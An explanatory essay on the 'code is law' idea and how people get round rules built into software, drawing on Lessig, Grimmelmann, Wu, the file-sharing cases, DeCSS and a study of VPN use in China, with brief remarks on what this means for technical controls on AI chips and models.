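# Code as law: how rules built into software are circumvented, and what this means for technical controls on AI

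## What does "code is law" mean?

"Code is law" is a slogan from legal theory that the American law professor Lawrence Lessig made famous in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. It means that the design of software and hardware governs what people can do, much as statutes and courts do, and that the people who write software therefore hold a kind of governing power. For example, when a website requires a password, nobody has to catch or punish visitors who lack one, because the page does not open for them.

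The general term for this is technical enforcement, which means securing compliance through the design of software or hardware instead of through punishment afterwards. Governments, companies and researchers now propose it for artificial intelligence, with measures such as chips that report their location or stop working without a permit. It is already used in places. Developers, for example, train AI models to refuse harmful requests. All of these measures invite circumvention, which here means doing what a technical rule's designers wanted to prevent, whether or not the rule itself breaks. How serious that is depends partly on what kind of rule software makes, which lawyers have debated since the 1990s.

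### Four constraints on a driver

In *Code version 2.0*, the revised edition of his book, Lessig (2006) names four things that constrain people: law, social norms, markets and architecture. He uses "architecture" to mean the physical world as people find it, including the parts that other people built.

Law, norms, markets and architecture can all discourage speeding. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) gives the legal example of a 55 mph highway limit, with a penalty for breaking it. Norms work through other people's disapproval, such as a passenger's grumbling or neighbours' glares. The paper gives no market example for speeding, but fast driving burns more petrol, and insurers tend to charge more after a conviction. A speed bump is an architectural constraint that serves the same purpose as the limit, and a driver who ignores it risks damaging the car's suspension straight away.

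A driver who breaks the speed limit may be punished later or not at all, whereas a speed bump takes effect immediately. The limit also depends on police, prosecutors and judges, any of whom can decline to enforce it. The bump works without them, even on drivers who don't know it is there, whereas a law can deter only people who know about it.

Lessig uses nuclear missiles to show what is at stake when people are taken out of enforcement. Under the original design, crews in the silos had to carry out the order to launch, and the army's tests showed that it could not fully rely on them to do so. Wiring every missile to one button on the president's desk would solve that problem, but it would also leave no one able to refuse the order.

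On a computer, code takes the place of architecture. Lessig's main example in his 1999 book was America Online, then a leading internet service, and *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000), a review of the book, quotes the passage at length. A member could have up to five screen names, each a separate identity. No member could address more than twenty-three people at once, and there was no public space where a larger crowd could gather, though the owners could write to everyone. These limits, rather than any rule against protest, made a mass protest on the service nearly impossible.

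Lessig credits the idea to William Mitchell, an architecture professor at MIT, who called code the "law" of cyberspace in his 1995 book *City of Bits*. Elon University's online record of early predictions about the internet includes another line of Mitchell's: "Control of code is power." Joel Reidenberg, a law professor at Fordham, gave the idea a Latin name, *Lex Informatica*. Reidenberg (1997) argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on the people who use a network, and that policymakers should learn to recognise and encourage those rules. Kaminski (2023) takes the article's lesson to be that technology is itself a regulatory force, and that the people and institutions who shape it are mostly outside the legal system.

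### Governing people by governing programmers

Lessig added the argument that because code regulates people, and governments and companies can regulate code, they can regulate people through code.

Lessig was answering a belief common in the 1990s, that governments could never control the internet because its design hid who people were, where they were and what they were sending. He agreed that the design hid these things, but argued that governments could change the design by regulating how companies build the network. Once the companies had rebuilt it, governments could regulate people's behaviour on it too.

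Telephone tapping is his clearest case. In older networks a call travelled along a predictable wire, which the police could tap. Newer networks break a call into packets that may take many routes. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires telephone companies to design their networks so that wiretaps remain possible. Congress could instead have responded with longer prison sentences or more detectives. In August 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the Act's principle to calls carried over the internet.

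Lessig acknowledges that governments can't always regulate code, and that their success depends on who writes it. In the 1990s the US government backed the Clipper chip, an encryption device that left the authorities a way to decrypt conversations, and subsidised it in the hope that a low price would make it the standard. The plan failed because buyers distrusted the secret design and the government's role in it. US restrictions on encryption software were more effective. Enthusiasts still got hold of strong encryption, as they had predicted, but IBM and Netscape would not sell products that broke US rules, so the restrictions held back the software that ordinary customers bought. Large companies with money at stake are easier to regulate than scattered volunteers acting on principle.

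Lessig worried that regulation through code would work without people noticing it, not that it would fail. In 1948 the Supreme Court struck down covenants that barred the sale of houses to people of particular races. Local communities then turned to zoning, and to highways and railway tracks that were hard to cross, and the segregation that followed looked like the result of private choices. Every driver knows that somebody put a speed bump there on purpose, but much software is more like those highways, because users don't recognize its restrictions as somebody's choice.

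### Why software differs from a wall

Lessig treats code as a kind of architecture. In *Regulation by Software*, published in the *Yale Law Journal*, James Grimmelmann (2005) thinks this is only partly right and identifies three properties of software. Software is automated, so it runs without further human decisions once the programmer has finished. It is immediate, meaning that it prevents a forbidden act instead of penalizing it. It is also plastic, because programmers can build almost any system they can describe precisely.

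Walls are also automatic and immediate, but they are far less plastic than software, which resembles law in this respect. A speed bump jolts ambulances and joyriders alike. Speed-limiting software in a car could hold the driver to 20 miles per hour outside a school on term-time mornings, exempt ambulances, and set a lower limit for anyone with two convictions. Doing this in a million cars would cost little more than doing it in one. But only the programmer has this flexibility, and the driver gets whatever rules the programmer chose.

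Grimmelmann derives four patterns from the three properties, and expects to find them wherever software regulates anybody.

The first is rigidity. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "no faster than 55", from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which require somebody to judge each case. Software is an extreme form of rule. It can consider only facts that the programmer thought to include and that are available at the moment of the act. A court can later take into account that a driver was rushing a child to hospital, but a speed limiter makes no exception for emergencies unless somebody planned for them. Human rules also tend to become less precise as they grow more complicated, because officials have to interpret them, while software rules stay precise however complicated they get. Grimmelmann's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997.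 The program fixed its reply to every position in advance, but no person could state the rule it followed, or apply it without working through millions of steps.

Deep Blue also shows how opaque software can be, but simple programs can be opaque too. Most streaming media players of the early 2000s had no button for saving a song or film. Their makers had deliberately left it out, usually to suit copyright holders, but users may never have realised that this was a choice. Responsibility is also hard to trace. A "page not found" message may come from a typing error, a dead connection, a fault somewhere along the route or a page that no longer exists, and the user cannot easily tell which. Grimmelmann thought the problem was worse because computers could not discuss their decisions. Chatbots can now explain a refusal fluently, but the explanation may not give the real cause.

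Software rules also cannot be ignored, and this is where they differ most from law. Courts mostly act only when someone complains. Whalers had at least three different customs for deciding who owned a harpooned whale, depending on the species, the waters and the hunting gear, and no court interfered so long as the whalers were content. Microsoft's Office XP, by contrast, used "product activation" to tie each copy to one computer. This stopped owners from making a copy for a friend, which copyright law would hardly ever have done in practice. When a software rule fits badly, users have to work around it or undo its effects every time. Grimmelmann claims only that software rules cannot be ignored, which is weaker than claiming that they cannot be circumvented.

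The most important pattern for circumvention is that software fails suddenly. In the programming language C, typing one equals sign instead of two turns a comparison into a command, and mistakes that small have opened security holes in operating systems. Attackers learn immediately whether an attempt has worked, and they can automate their attempts. The Blaster worm of 2003 contacted computers at random across the internet and tried the same attack on each, and it may have infected more than a million. By contrast, someone who thinks they have found a loophole in a statute may wait years to learn whether it holds, and a judge who dislikes the result can often close it. A program has no judge to do this, so it keeps applying the broken rule until a person notices.

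Software can still be a good way to regulate, and Grimmelmann uses the patterns as a checklist for judging when it is. Online auctions do well because the rules of sale are simple, buyers and sellers monitor each other, and if the site crashes, the goods are unharmed and trading resumes. Software that restricts the copying of music and films does badly because its users have reason to defeat it and a failure can undo the whole scheme. A control on AI chips looks more like copy restriction than like an auction, at least when it restrains the chip's owner.

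### What the slogan does not claim

Lessig meant by "code is law" that code performs some of the functions of law. The phrase is easy to misread as a statement about legal authority. He grants the lawyers' objection that law and code differ for the people subject to them, who can see a limit on pollution as an expression of their society's values but may find nothing comparable behind a software restriction. He proposes only to set that difference aside for a while to see what else he can learn. Grimmelmann calls the phrase a misleading way of saying that code is architecture. On either reading, it doesn't support a defendant who argues that the program allowed the act.

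"Code is law" also doesn't mean that code always succeeds in constraining people. Lessig writes that there will always be ways to escape, but thinks imperfect controls can still do their job. Grimmelmann notes that software stops constraining a person who hacks or evades it, and that society may then need ordinary punishment to deter others. The claim that software acts in advance therefore applies only when the software works.

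### Post's objection

David Post, a law professor at Temple University with libertarian sympathies, agrees with more of Lessig's argument than the title of his review suggests. He accepts that code regulates and that designs carry values, and he calls Lessig's account of this "truly dazzling", but he disagrees with Lessig over how to respond.

In *On liberty in cyberspace*, a short essay of January 2000, Lessig argued that people will decide how code regulates in any case, so the only question is whether the public has a say or leaves it to the coders. Post disputes two steps in this argument. First, Lessig tends to write as if commerce will produce a single architecture of control, and Post sees no reason to expect that. If one bookseller's software forbids browsing, readers who like to browse can go to another, so having many architectures lets people choose which controls to live under.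 Second, Post denies that a choice between values has to be a collective one. English is full of values and shapes how its speakers think, yet no ministry decides how it should develop, and Post would be terrified if one tried to.

Lessig and Post had already clashed over a real case. The Mail Abuse Prevention System kept a blacklist of internet providers that it accused of helping spammers, and other providers could choose to delete all mail to and from those on the list. Lessig called the people behind such schemes vigilantes, while Post saw them as activists and their blacklist as a reasonable way to make policy from the bottom up.

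The comparison with English seems weaker than the point about choice, because nobody owns English or can change it overnight for every speaker, while a software company can do roughly that with the software its customers use. The early evidence for the drift towards control was mixed. Lessig conceded in 2006 that some of his predictions had not come true, but he also pointed to the tools that companies had built for commercial reasons to identify and locate users.

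In his review, Post does not dispute that code regulates, but he adds that the more alternatives people have, the less code constrains them. A rule in one product has little effect on someone who can switch to another. Switching to a product, supplier or system that the rule does not cover is called substitution, and it requires no hacking.

### Terms for the AI cases

Controls on AI involve AI chips and trained models, which neither Lessig nor Grimmelmann had to consider. An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Training produces the model's weights, a large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Grimmelmann describes a programmer who decides the response to every case beforehand. That accurately describes a permit check on a chip, but it poorly describes a model that has learned to refuse certain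 requests, because nobody writes the model's weights by hand.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the operator can filter requests and block users. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them, and the developer can't switch off those copies.

Export controls are government limits on selling or sending listed goods, in this case advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. They are ordinary laws, backed by penalties, and several of the technical proposals aim to help enforce them. Many of those proposals rely on attestation, in which a device signs a message with a secret key it holds, as evidence of its identity or state. This evidence is reliable only while the key stays secret, because anyone who extracts the key can sign the same message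 from somewhere else.

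## How do people get around rules built into software?

People can get around a technical rule by extracting a secret key or, as Post pointed out, by moving to a rival product. In *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), Tim Wu, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, offered a theory of when people try to get around a rule and which method they choose. He thought that Lessig and other scholars of code had studied the regulator's options in detail, from statutes to social norms to software, but had paid much less attention to how the regulated react.

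Programmers can work for people who are regulated as well as for the regulator. Wu compares such programmers to tax lawyers, who look for gaps between a law's stated aim and what it covers, then arrange a client's affairs to fit those gaps. Most of his article is about software that people use to get around laws, but he meant the framework to apply to any source of regulation, so it also covers people who face rules built into software.

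### Changing a rule or avoiding it

People who dislike a law can try to change it or avoid it. American makers of dietary supplements got the law changed. In the early 1990s, after several widely reported deaths, the Food and Drug Administration proposed to regulate popular supplements like other drugs, which would have required proof that they worked and carefully chosen doses. The industry lobbied against this at great expense, and in 1994 Congress limited the agency's authority over supplements.

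Avoidance leaves the law in place but reduces its burden on a particular person. Wu divides it into evasion and avoision. Evasion means breaking a rule while reducing the chance of being caught or stopped, as when a bank robber wears a mask or a driver buys a radar detector. Avoision, a term Wu takes from the legal scholar Leo Katz, means staying within a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. For example, a taxpayer who can't deduct a gift to her son may devise a complicated loan that has the same effect, which she can report openly on her tax return.

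Whether people try to change a law or avoid it depends largely on how organised they are. A change in the law benefits everyone the law covers, including those who did nothing to bring it about. When the United States repealed Prohibition, people who had given no money to the campaign could drink legally too. Everyone therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, and a large, scattered group may never get started. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in 1965, and concluded that small or already organised groups get their way in politics while the "forgotten groups" suffer in silence. Wu thinks that forgotten groups often avoid the laws they dislike instead, whenever that is convenient. People can do this without organising, as a driver does by using a radar detector.

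Avoiding a rule can benefit other people too. An officer who has taken one bribe may be easier to bribe again, and competitors can copy one firm's tax scheme. Wu argues that people still pay bribes because they benefit directly, whereas the benefits of lobbying are shared, so everyone hopes someone else will pay for it. He compares bribery to popcorn, which makes the whole room smell good but which people buy because they want to eat it, and lobbying to incense, which only scents the room.

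Avoidance can also be a business. The makers of radar detectors, for example, work out a way around a law once and then sell it to thousands of people who would never have organised themselves.

### When avoidance pays

Wu starts from the standard economic account of crime. Let B be what a person gains by breaking a rule, S the penalty, and p the chance of having to pay it. The person breaks the rule when

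B > pS.

Now suppose that spending an amount a on avoidance lowers the chance of punishment from p to q. A person who has complied so far will pay for avoidance and break the rule when

B > a + qS.

Wu illustrates this with a speeding driver (the numbers here are invented). Driving at 80 mph in a 55 mph zone is worth $50 to the driver. The fine is $500 and the chance of getting it is 20 per cent, so the expected penalty is $100 and the driver keeps to the limit. Then a $40 radar detector that removes any chance of a fine comes on the market. The driver buys one, speeds, and comes out $10 ahead.

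If the detector were less reliable and left a 5 per cent chance of a fine, speeding would no longer be worthwhile, because it would cost $40 plus an expected $25. The driver breaks even at 2 per cent, so the police would only need to defeat the detector occasionally to make the driver comply again.

If radar detectors worked perfectly, raising the speeding fine to $5,000 would achieve nothing, because no one who owned a detector would ever pay it. Compliance would then depend, in Wu's words, on "how much it costs to buy a way out". If the price of a detector fell to $1, even drivers with little to gain from speeding might buy one.

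People who would break the rule anyway will buy a circumvention tool if it costs less than the amount by which it reduces their expected penalty, (p − q)S. A driver who values speed at $150, for example, already accepts an expected penalty of $100 and will buy any detector priced below that reduction. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, whose model Wu builds on, started with people who had already broken the law, while Wu was more interested in those who still complied. Some buyers of a circumvention tool were never obeying the rule, which matters when judging how much harm the tool does.

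The same driver has no reason to lobby. If a campaign to repeal the speed limit cost $100,000, one driver with $50 at stake would not pay for it. A hundred thousand drivers could pay $1 each and gain $5 million between them, but they have no way to split the cost.

A lock changes the arithmetic. A speeding driver who gets a ticket has still arrived early, whereas somebody who fails to open a lock gets nothing. If q now stands for the chance that the lock holds, and S for any penalty on a failed attempt, trying pays when

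(1 − q)B > a + qS.

Often S is close to zero, because a person who fails can simply try again. Some software does punish failure, for instance by closing an account after several wrong passwords. Where it doesn't, the designer's main options are to make the lock harder to open or to make each attempt take more effort. Both become harder once a skilled person has shared a working method, because a falls for everybody else.

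### Five routes round a technical rule

Expanding Wu's categories to cover rules in software or hardware gives five ways to get around them. People can break the mechanism, feed it false information, follow the rule's wording but not its purpose, use another system instead, or get the rule changed.

Some people disable or bypass the mechanism that applies a rule. For example, the makers of KaZaA, a file-sharing program of the early 2000s, charged other companies for access to the network it ran on. Several groups of programmers worked out how the network's software communicated and wrote their own programs that joined without permission.

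People can get around a rule by giving the software false information, so that it works as designed but on the wrong facts. A child can get past an age check by typing an earlier year of birth. File-sharing networks had a similar weakness because they couldn't reliably check whether a file contained the song it was labeled as. Record companies could flood them with dummy or broken files, making users waste time looking for good ones. Wu found reports of such attacks hard to verify.

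People can get around a rule while staying within its wording, because the rule has to describe what it forbids and that description may not match its purpose. A filter that blocks a listed word will miss the same word with one letter changed, and a chipmaker can design a chip to fall just under an export threshold. Aereo, an American television company, tried this with copyright law. It streamed broadcast television to subscribers over the internet using thousands of antennas. *Aereo's Errors* (2014) explains that each antenna served only one subscriber at a time. The company hoped this meant it was not transmitting programmes "to the public", which requires the copyright owner's permission.

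The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014. According to the University of Akron's *Supreme Court Says Aereo has to Play by the Rules*, a lower-court judge had called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance" (an absurdly complicated machine for a simple job), and the Supreme Court looked to the result and the commercial purpose. A word filter can't take result or purpose into account.

In July 2000, when a judge issued an injunction against the file-sharing service Napster, thousands of its users tried to switch to a rival called Gnutella. This is an example of substitution, which Wu treats as a kind of avoision. He gives the example of a person who becomes an alcoholic, which is legal, instead of a crack addict. For technical rules, substitution is worth separating from other kinds of avoision because better wording can close a gap in a rule but can't stop people from switching to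 a rival system that the rule's owner doesn't control.

To get a rule changed, people have to persuade whoever controls it, which may be the software's owner or the government that requires it. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) study companies whose business plans depend on changing the law. Some of them operate in legal grey areas and try to grow "too big to ban". According to Pollman and Barry, Uber pushed the limits of local transport laws around the world and rallied its riders and drivers to pressure politicians and regulators. This complicates Wu's split between avoidance and change, because taxi passengers are a scattered group that rarely lobbies, but a company that has signed them up as customers can organise them.

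A stronger lock stops only people who try to break it. If people enter false information, the designer needs better evidence, such as an identity document instead of a typed birthday. If they exploit gaps in a rule's wording, the designer needs to write a new rule. People who switch to a substitute that the rule doesn't cover will stop only when the rule is extended to cover it. No lock can prevent people from lobbying to change the rule.

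Stronger copy protection can encourage people to switch to unauthorised copies, because only paying customers have to put up with the restrictions. Wu notes that unless the protection cuts off unauthorised copies completely, it makes the legal product less attractive than what people can get from a file-sharing network.

### From Napster to KaZaA

Wu's main case is file-sharing, in which programmers redesigned their software several times to get around copyright law. The rule here was a law rather than part of the software, but enforcement depended on a few points of control, as it does in many technical schemes. With each redesign, the programmers tried to remove one of those points.

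Copyright law applies to everyone who reads, watches or listens, but for most of its history copyright owners left those people alone. Wu found almost no attempt to enforce copyright against individuals for home copying before 1990. Copyright owners instead pursued the few businesses able to copy and distribute works on a large scale, at first publishers and later also record manufacturers and film studios. The law professor Reinier Kraakman called such businesses gatekeepers. Doctors are gatekeepers in drug law, since most people can't get a prescription drug unless a doctor agrees.

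Gatekeepers are useful only while few others can do what they do. By the 1990s anyone with a computer could make a perfect copy of a song, but distributing it to millions was still difficult. MP3.com put a huge collection of songs on its own servers for customers who already owned the CDs. The record industry sued and won, because MP3.com was plainly a large central copier like the earlier gatekeepers.

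Napster appeared in June 1999 and left the songs on its users' own computers. Its servers held an index of which users had which songs. A user searched the index and then copied the song directly from another user's machine. In February 2001, analysts estimated that users were trading nearly three billion songs a month.

The index also gave Napster control over who could share songs through it. Eighteen record companies sued in December 1999, and Napster replied that it merely provided a listing service, which people could use legally or illegally. That defence had a precedent in a 1984 case, when the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for what people did with its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. But Sony had no power over a recorder after selling it, whereas Napster could shut out users who supplied infringing songs. The courts held Napster liable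 largely because it had that control, and the company went bankrupt.

Gnutella, which two programmers at a subsidiary of America Online released in March 2000, did away with the central index. Every computer on the network had the same role, and a search passed from one machine to the next. When AOL stopped the project, volunteers took it over. Gnutella was a protocol, a shared set of rules for communicating, and anyone could write a program that used it. Nobody owned the network, just as nobody owns email. When Wu wrote in 2003, no one had sued Gnutella's main developers for their work on it.

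The design made Gnutella a worse service. The rush of users from Napster in July 2000 helped crash the network, which was then unusable for more than a month. Nobody could make users share files, and a study at Xerox's research centre found that almost 70 per cent of them shared none. In the model, this inconvenience is part of a, the cost of avoidance, even though the software was free.

KaZaA and its network, FastTrack, were a compromise between the two designs. The computers of users with fast connections, such as students on university networks, became "superpeers" and did most of the work for the others. A central server still registered users and logged them in, but the company could not shut the network down. By late 2001, two to four million people were using FastTrack at any one time. KaZaA's parent company was incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law, and Grokster, which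 paid to use the same network, kept its servers on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

In October 2001 the music industry sued three companies on the network, KaZaA, Grokster and StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus. In April 2003 a district judge ruled in favour of Grokster and StreamCast. The judge found that if either company had closed down and switched off its computers, users could have continued sharing files with little or no interruption. The redesign had put the two companies in the same legal position as Sony rather than Napster.

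Wu correctly doubted that the ruling would survive appeal. In *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that anyone who distributes a device to promote its use for copyright infringement is liable for the infringements that result. The programmers had designed their software to avoid liability under a test of control, and the Court added a test of purpose. But the decision could not restore the central index. BitTorrent, which became the leading file-sharing technology, was again a protocol without an owner, and the company of the same name was careful to advertise the protocol's lawful uses.

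Copyright owners also tried to turn internet providers into new gatekeepers by suing those that kept serving customers accused of piracy. They won a billion-dollar verdict against one provider, Cox, but in March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) rejected the theory behind it and repeated that knowing about infringement does not alone make a provider liable. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* reports that the Court ruled 9–0 for Cox because the company had neither induced the infringement nor provided a service tailored to it. Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reports that the labels' similar cases against other providers have since ended, except for one against RCN, which has asked a court to dismiss it.

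### Why copyright was an easy target

Wu thought file-sharing programs succeeded because copyright had two weaknesses that few other laws share. Enforcement depended on gatekeepers, and the public saw little wrong with breaking the rule. His conclusion was much narrower than that of some internet activists, who took file-sharing as proof that programmers could defeat almost any law.

The evidence for weak norms is fairly good. In a 1989 survey for Congress, 63 per cent of people thought it acceptable to tape music for a friend, while 76 per cent thought it unacceptable to sell copies. A Pew survey in 2000 found that 78 per cent of people who downloaded music did not consider it stealing. The programs made sharing music with millions of strangers feel like taping an album for a friend. Nobody paid for a song, and users joined a "community", which in one program, BearShare, had a friendly cartoon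 bear as its emblem.

Downloaders also depended on other people obeying copyright law. Copying a song does not use it up, so musicians still had a reason to record as long as most listeners kept buying CDs. In the late 1990s only a minority had the computers and internet connections needed to download music, and Wu thinks the arrangement worked best while that was true. Tax dodgers similarly rely on other people to pay for the public services they want.

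Wu's argument explains file sharing well, but one case can't show that both weaknesses are necessary, because copyright had both. His briefer examples suggest that one may sometimes be enough. Online casinos, for example, escaped gambling laws by moving their servers abroad, which would have worked whatever the public thought of gambling.

Every rule benefits somebody, and those people fight back against circumvention when they are organised. The American record industry's trade association spent $14.7 million in 1995 and had a budget of $44 million by 2001. The wider industry also pressed for new laws, including one against breaking copy protection. But when shoppers avoided state taxes by buying from catalogues and websites, the people who benefited from those taxes did little, because they were as scattered as the drivers in Wu's example.

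### From hiding to mimicry

In *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet*, a reply to Pollman and Barry, Wu (2017) found that a second generation of companies had learned from the first. The internet businesses of the late 1990s and early 2000s had often relied on concealment or geography. Their successors largely gave these up, and the most successful turned to what Wu calls mimicry, shaping a regulated activity to resemble an unregulated one. Mimicry is close to what he called avoision in 2003, and file-sharing programs had already used it when they imitated home taping.

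Wu thought some such avoidance was useful. Laws can become obsolete and "do not challenge themselves", so somebody has to prompt a second look, as civil rights protesters did. He considered other avoidance no better than tax evasion. He favoured some tolerance, combined with vigorous enforcement of all but the most obviously obsolete laws, so that the public could argue over whether an old law was still worth having. This approach fits cases such as Uber, which defied regulators in public. It is harder to apply to software rules, because people usually get round them in private and the owner can close the loophole without defending the rule.

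## How leaky can a technical control be and still work?

Once someone shares a working way around a technical control, everyone else can get past it more easily. In 2002, four engineers at Microsoft argued that this dooms copy protection, because a control that stops nearly everyone still fails if the few who can break it share the content. Lessig and others thought that no rule stops everyone and that leaky rules usually work well enough. Which view fits a particular control depends mainly on how much harm one person can do after getting past it.

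### Break once, break everywhere

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues made the pessimistic argument. "Darknet" now usually means hidden websites, but they used it for all the ways people share digital works, from file-sharing programs to copying a disc for a friend. They started from three assumptions:

1. Some of the people who receive any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
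2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people to one another.

Suppose a studio sells a film with a copy lock to a million people, and only one of them can break it. That person makes an unlocked file and gives it to friends, who pass on copies. Nobody after the first person needs any skill, because the file no longer has a lock. A stronger lock might reduce the number of people able to break it from a thousand to one, but the film would still get out. It might also leak from inside the studio before anyone had locked it.

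The engineers limited their argument to works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, which usually have few holders. *DarkNet* (2002), a post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, summed up the argument as "break once, infringe anywhere". On this view, copy protection has to be perfect, because one unlocked copy can supply everyone who wants the work.

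The encryption on DVDs was the engineers' standard example of a weak lock. According to a federal court's findings in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the film studios adopted the Content Scramble System, or CSS, in 1996 and began selling DVDs early the next year. CSS scrambled each film so that only a player with the right keys could show it. Hundreds of manufacturers licensed the technology under strict terms, including a ban on making players that would help people copy the discs.

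In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms studied one licensed player and worked out the encryption method and the keys. They wrote a program called DeCSS that turned a DVD into an ordinary file of almost the same quality, and Johansen put it on his website. The studios found out in October and sent letters demanding that sites remove it. Some did, but within months hundreds of others said they were offering it, and people printed the code on T-shirts. All DVD players used the same scheme, so what the three had learned from one player worked on discs made for all of them.

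The DVD business survived DeCSS. When the court ruled in 2000, more than five million American households owned a player and the studios were releasing over forty new titles a month. Two years later, Biddle and colleagues wrote that protected DVDs had "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry". They thought that only very determined or price-conscious people would download a film when they could rent one for a few dollars. The licences probably helped too, because ordinary shop-bought players still wouldn't copy a disc. DeCSS supports the claim that popular works leak, but it is much weaker evidence that a leak ruins the business the control protects.

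### What a break costs each person

A simple formula gives the cost of getting past a lock:

cost per person = K/n + c

Here K is the cost of finding a break, n is the number of people who share it, and c is the money or effort each of them spends each time they apply it. The total is one way to calculate a, the cost of avoidance in Wu's model.

As a made-up example, suppose a software lock and a physical lock each take $1 million of expert work to break first. After that, anyone can get past the software lock by running a program, for about a dollar's worth of effort, while the physical lock still needs a technician to work on every device, which costs $5,000 each time.

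| People sharing the break | Software lock, cost each | Physical lock, cost each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,001 | $1,005,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,001 | $6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $2 | $5,001 |

Sharing pushes K/n towards zero but doesn't change c. The two locks were equally hard for the experts to break, but with a million users, one costs each user $2 to get past and the other more than $5,000.

Whether $5,000 is enough depends on the value of what the control protects. It would deter anyone who wants a $20 film, but perhaps not the owner of a $30,000 AI chip. An owner with 10,000 such chips would pay K once and c for each chip, a total of $51 million, which is only about a sixth of what the chips cost.

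Films have another weakness that chips lack. Once one person has unlocked a film, other people can copy the unlocked version without breaking the lock themselves, so c is just the effort of downloading it. A chip can't be downloaded, so someone who gets one to run without permission has only that chip, and other people can copy at most the method. Open-weight models are more like films, because anyone can pass on a modified copy.

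Besides trying to raise K or c, designers can keep n small. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that a pay-television company's losses from piracy grow with the number of customers who share a key. They thought cable companies were safer than satellite companies, because cable could more cheaply send separate signals to small groups. Broadcasters also changed their keys every few seconds, so a stolen key soon stopped working.

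Updates make attackers pay K, the cost of a break, again. If the maker of the imaginary software lock replaces it every three months, and a thousand people share each break, each of them pays about $4,000 a year instead of $1,000. Hardware is much harder to replace. Biddle and colleagues discussed proposals to put compulsory copy detectors into sound and video cards. They predicted that the detectors would be useless within days, while buyers would expect to keep the cards for years.

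Another option is to leave the work unlocked but hide a mark in each copy that identifies its buyer. Someone who tries to remove the mark may never be sure it is gone, whereas someone who breaks a lock can see at once that it worked. But people who have several copies can compare them and damage the marks.

The formula gives an average, but people rarely share the work evenly. Johansen and his collaborators did the work themselves and gave the result away, so everyone else faced only c. A high K prevents this only if it exceeds the effort the most motivated attacker will put in, and some attackers are hobbyists who enjoy the work.

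Biddle and colleagues thought that how well a lock worked depended on how easily people could share files. Even a weak lock would be "highly effective" if people shared only within small, isolated groups, but even a sophisticated one would fail if they could share files instantly with everyone who wanted them. Real networks fall between these extremes. The engineers suspected that the quality of the lock might matter less than whether people could search one worldwide index of files. They expected that if the courts shut down the worldwide networks, students in dormitories and other groups of friends would take over, and popular works would spread from group to group through people who belonged to several.

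### The case for imperfect rules

When Lessig defended imperfect controls, he had in mind an internet where most sites could ask users to prove who they were. "Tiny controls, consistently enforced, are enough to direct very large animals," he wrote, adding that people were about as likely to resist such checks as cows were to resist wire fences. He thought people would comply largely because it was convenient, and that most would give a thumbprint if it was easier than a password.

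The cow analogy leaves out the problem that worried the Microsoft engineers, which is that once one cow breaks the fence, the rest of the herd can get out through the gap.

Jack Goldsmith, an American law professor, made a more detailed case in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). He was answering people who thought national laws could not work online because publishers could move abroad. Goldsmith agreed that publishers could move, but argued that a government could still make foreign material harder to get by regulating the users, internet providers and equipment within its borders.

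His example was CompuServe, an American online service with staff and servers in Germany. In December 1995 the Bavarian authorities threatened to prosecute it over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe had no way to block the groups only for German users, so it blocked them for all its customers worldwide. Afterwards it gave German users blocking software and started looking for a filter that would cover only Germany. The authorities could pressure a company with an office in their country, so they did not have to find the people who had posted the material.

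Goldsmith wrote that "regulation need not be perfect to be effective". Thieves crack safes and fifteen-year-olds get into bars with fake IDs, but few people conclude that safes and age limits are pointless. He asked whether a rule makes an activity difficult or expensive enough to bring it under acceptable control. This test is sensible, but applying it requires first deciding how much leakage is acceptable, which Goldsmith left to the regulator. His comparison also fits some rules better than others, because a fake ID gets only one teenager into a bar, while the DVD decryption program DeCSS worked for anyone who downloaded it.

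Neither side had measured much. Researchers have since tested how many people circumvent a control when they can, and how much it matters when they do.

### A free way past the censors

China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, including several major news sites. People can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. At the time of Chen and Yang's study, *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), some of these tools were free and others cost up to $25 a month, yet only about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

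To find out what would happen if access were free, Chen and Yang randomly divided 1,800 university students in Beijing into groups. One group carried on as before, and the others got a free tool for 18 months. For four of those months, some of the students with the tool also received small incentives to visit blocked Western news sites. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students with the tool visited, and surveyed all the students repeatedly.

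Nearly half of the students with free access never used it. Among those who did, almost none spent time on the blocked news sites. K/n + c was close to zero for these students, yet the censorship still kept most of them from the news. The darknet argument depends on the assumption that people will take what interests them, and without encouragement, foreign news did not interest these students enough.

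The incentives got students to read foreign news, and they kept reading it after the payments stopped and came to trust it more. At the end, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that fear of the government probably hadn't held the students back. They think the students had underestimated how useful the news would be to them.

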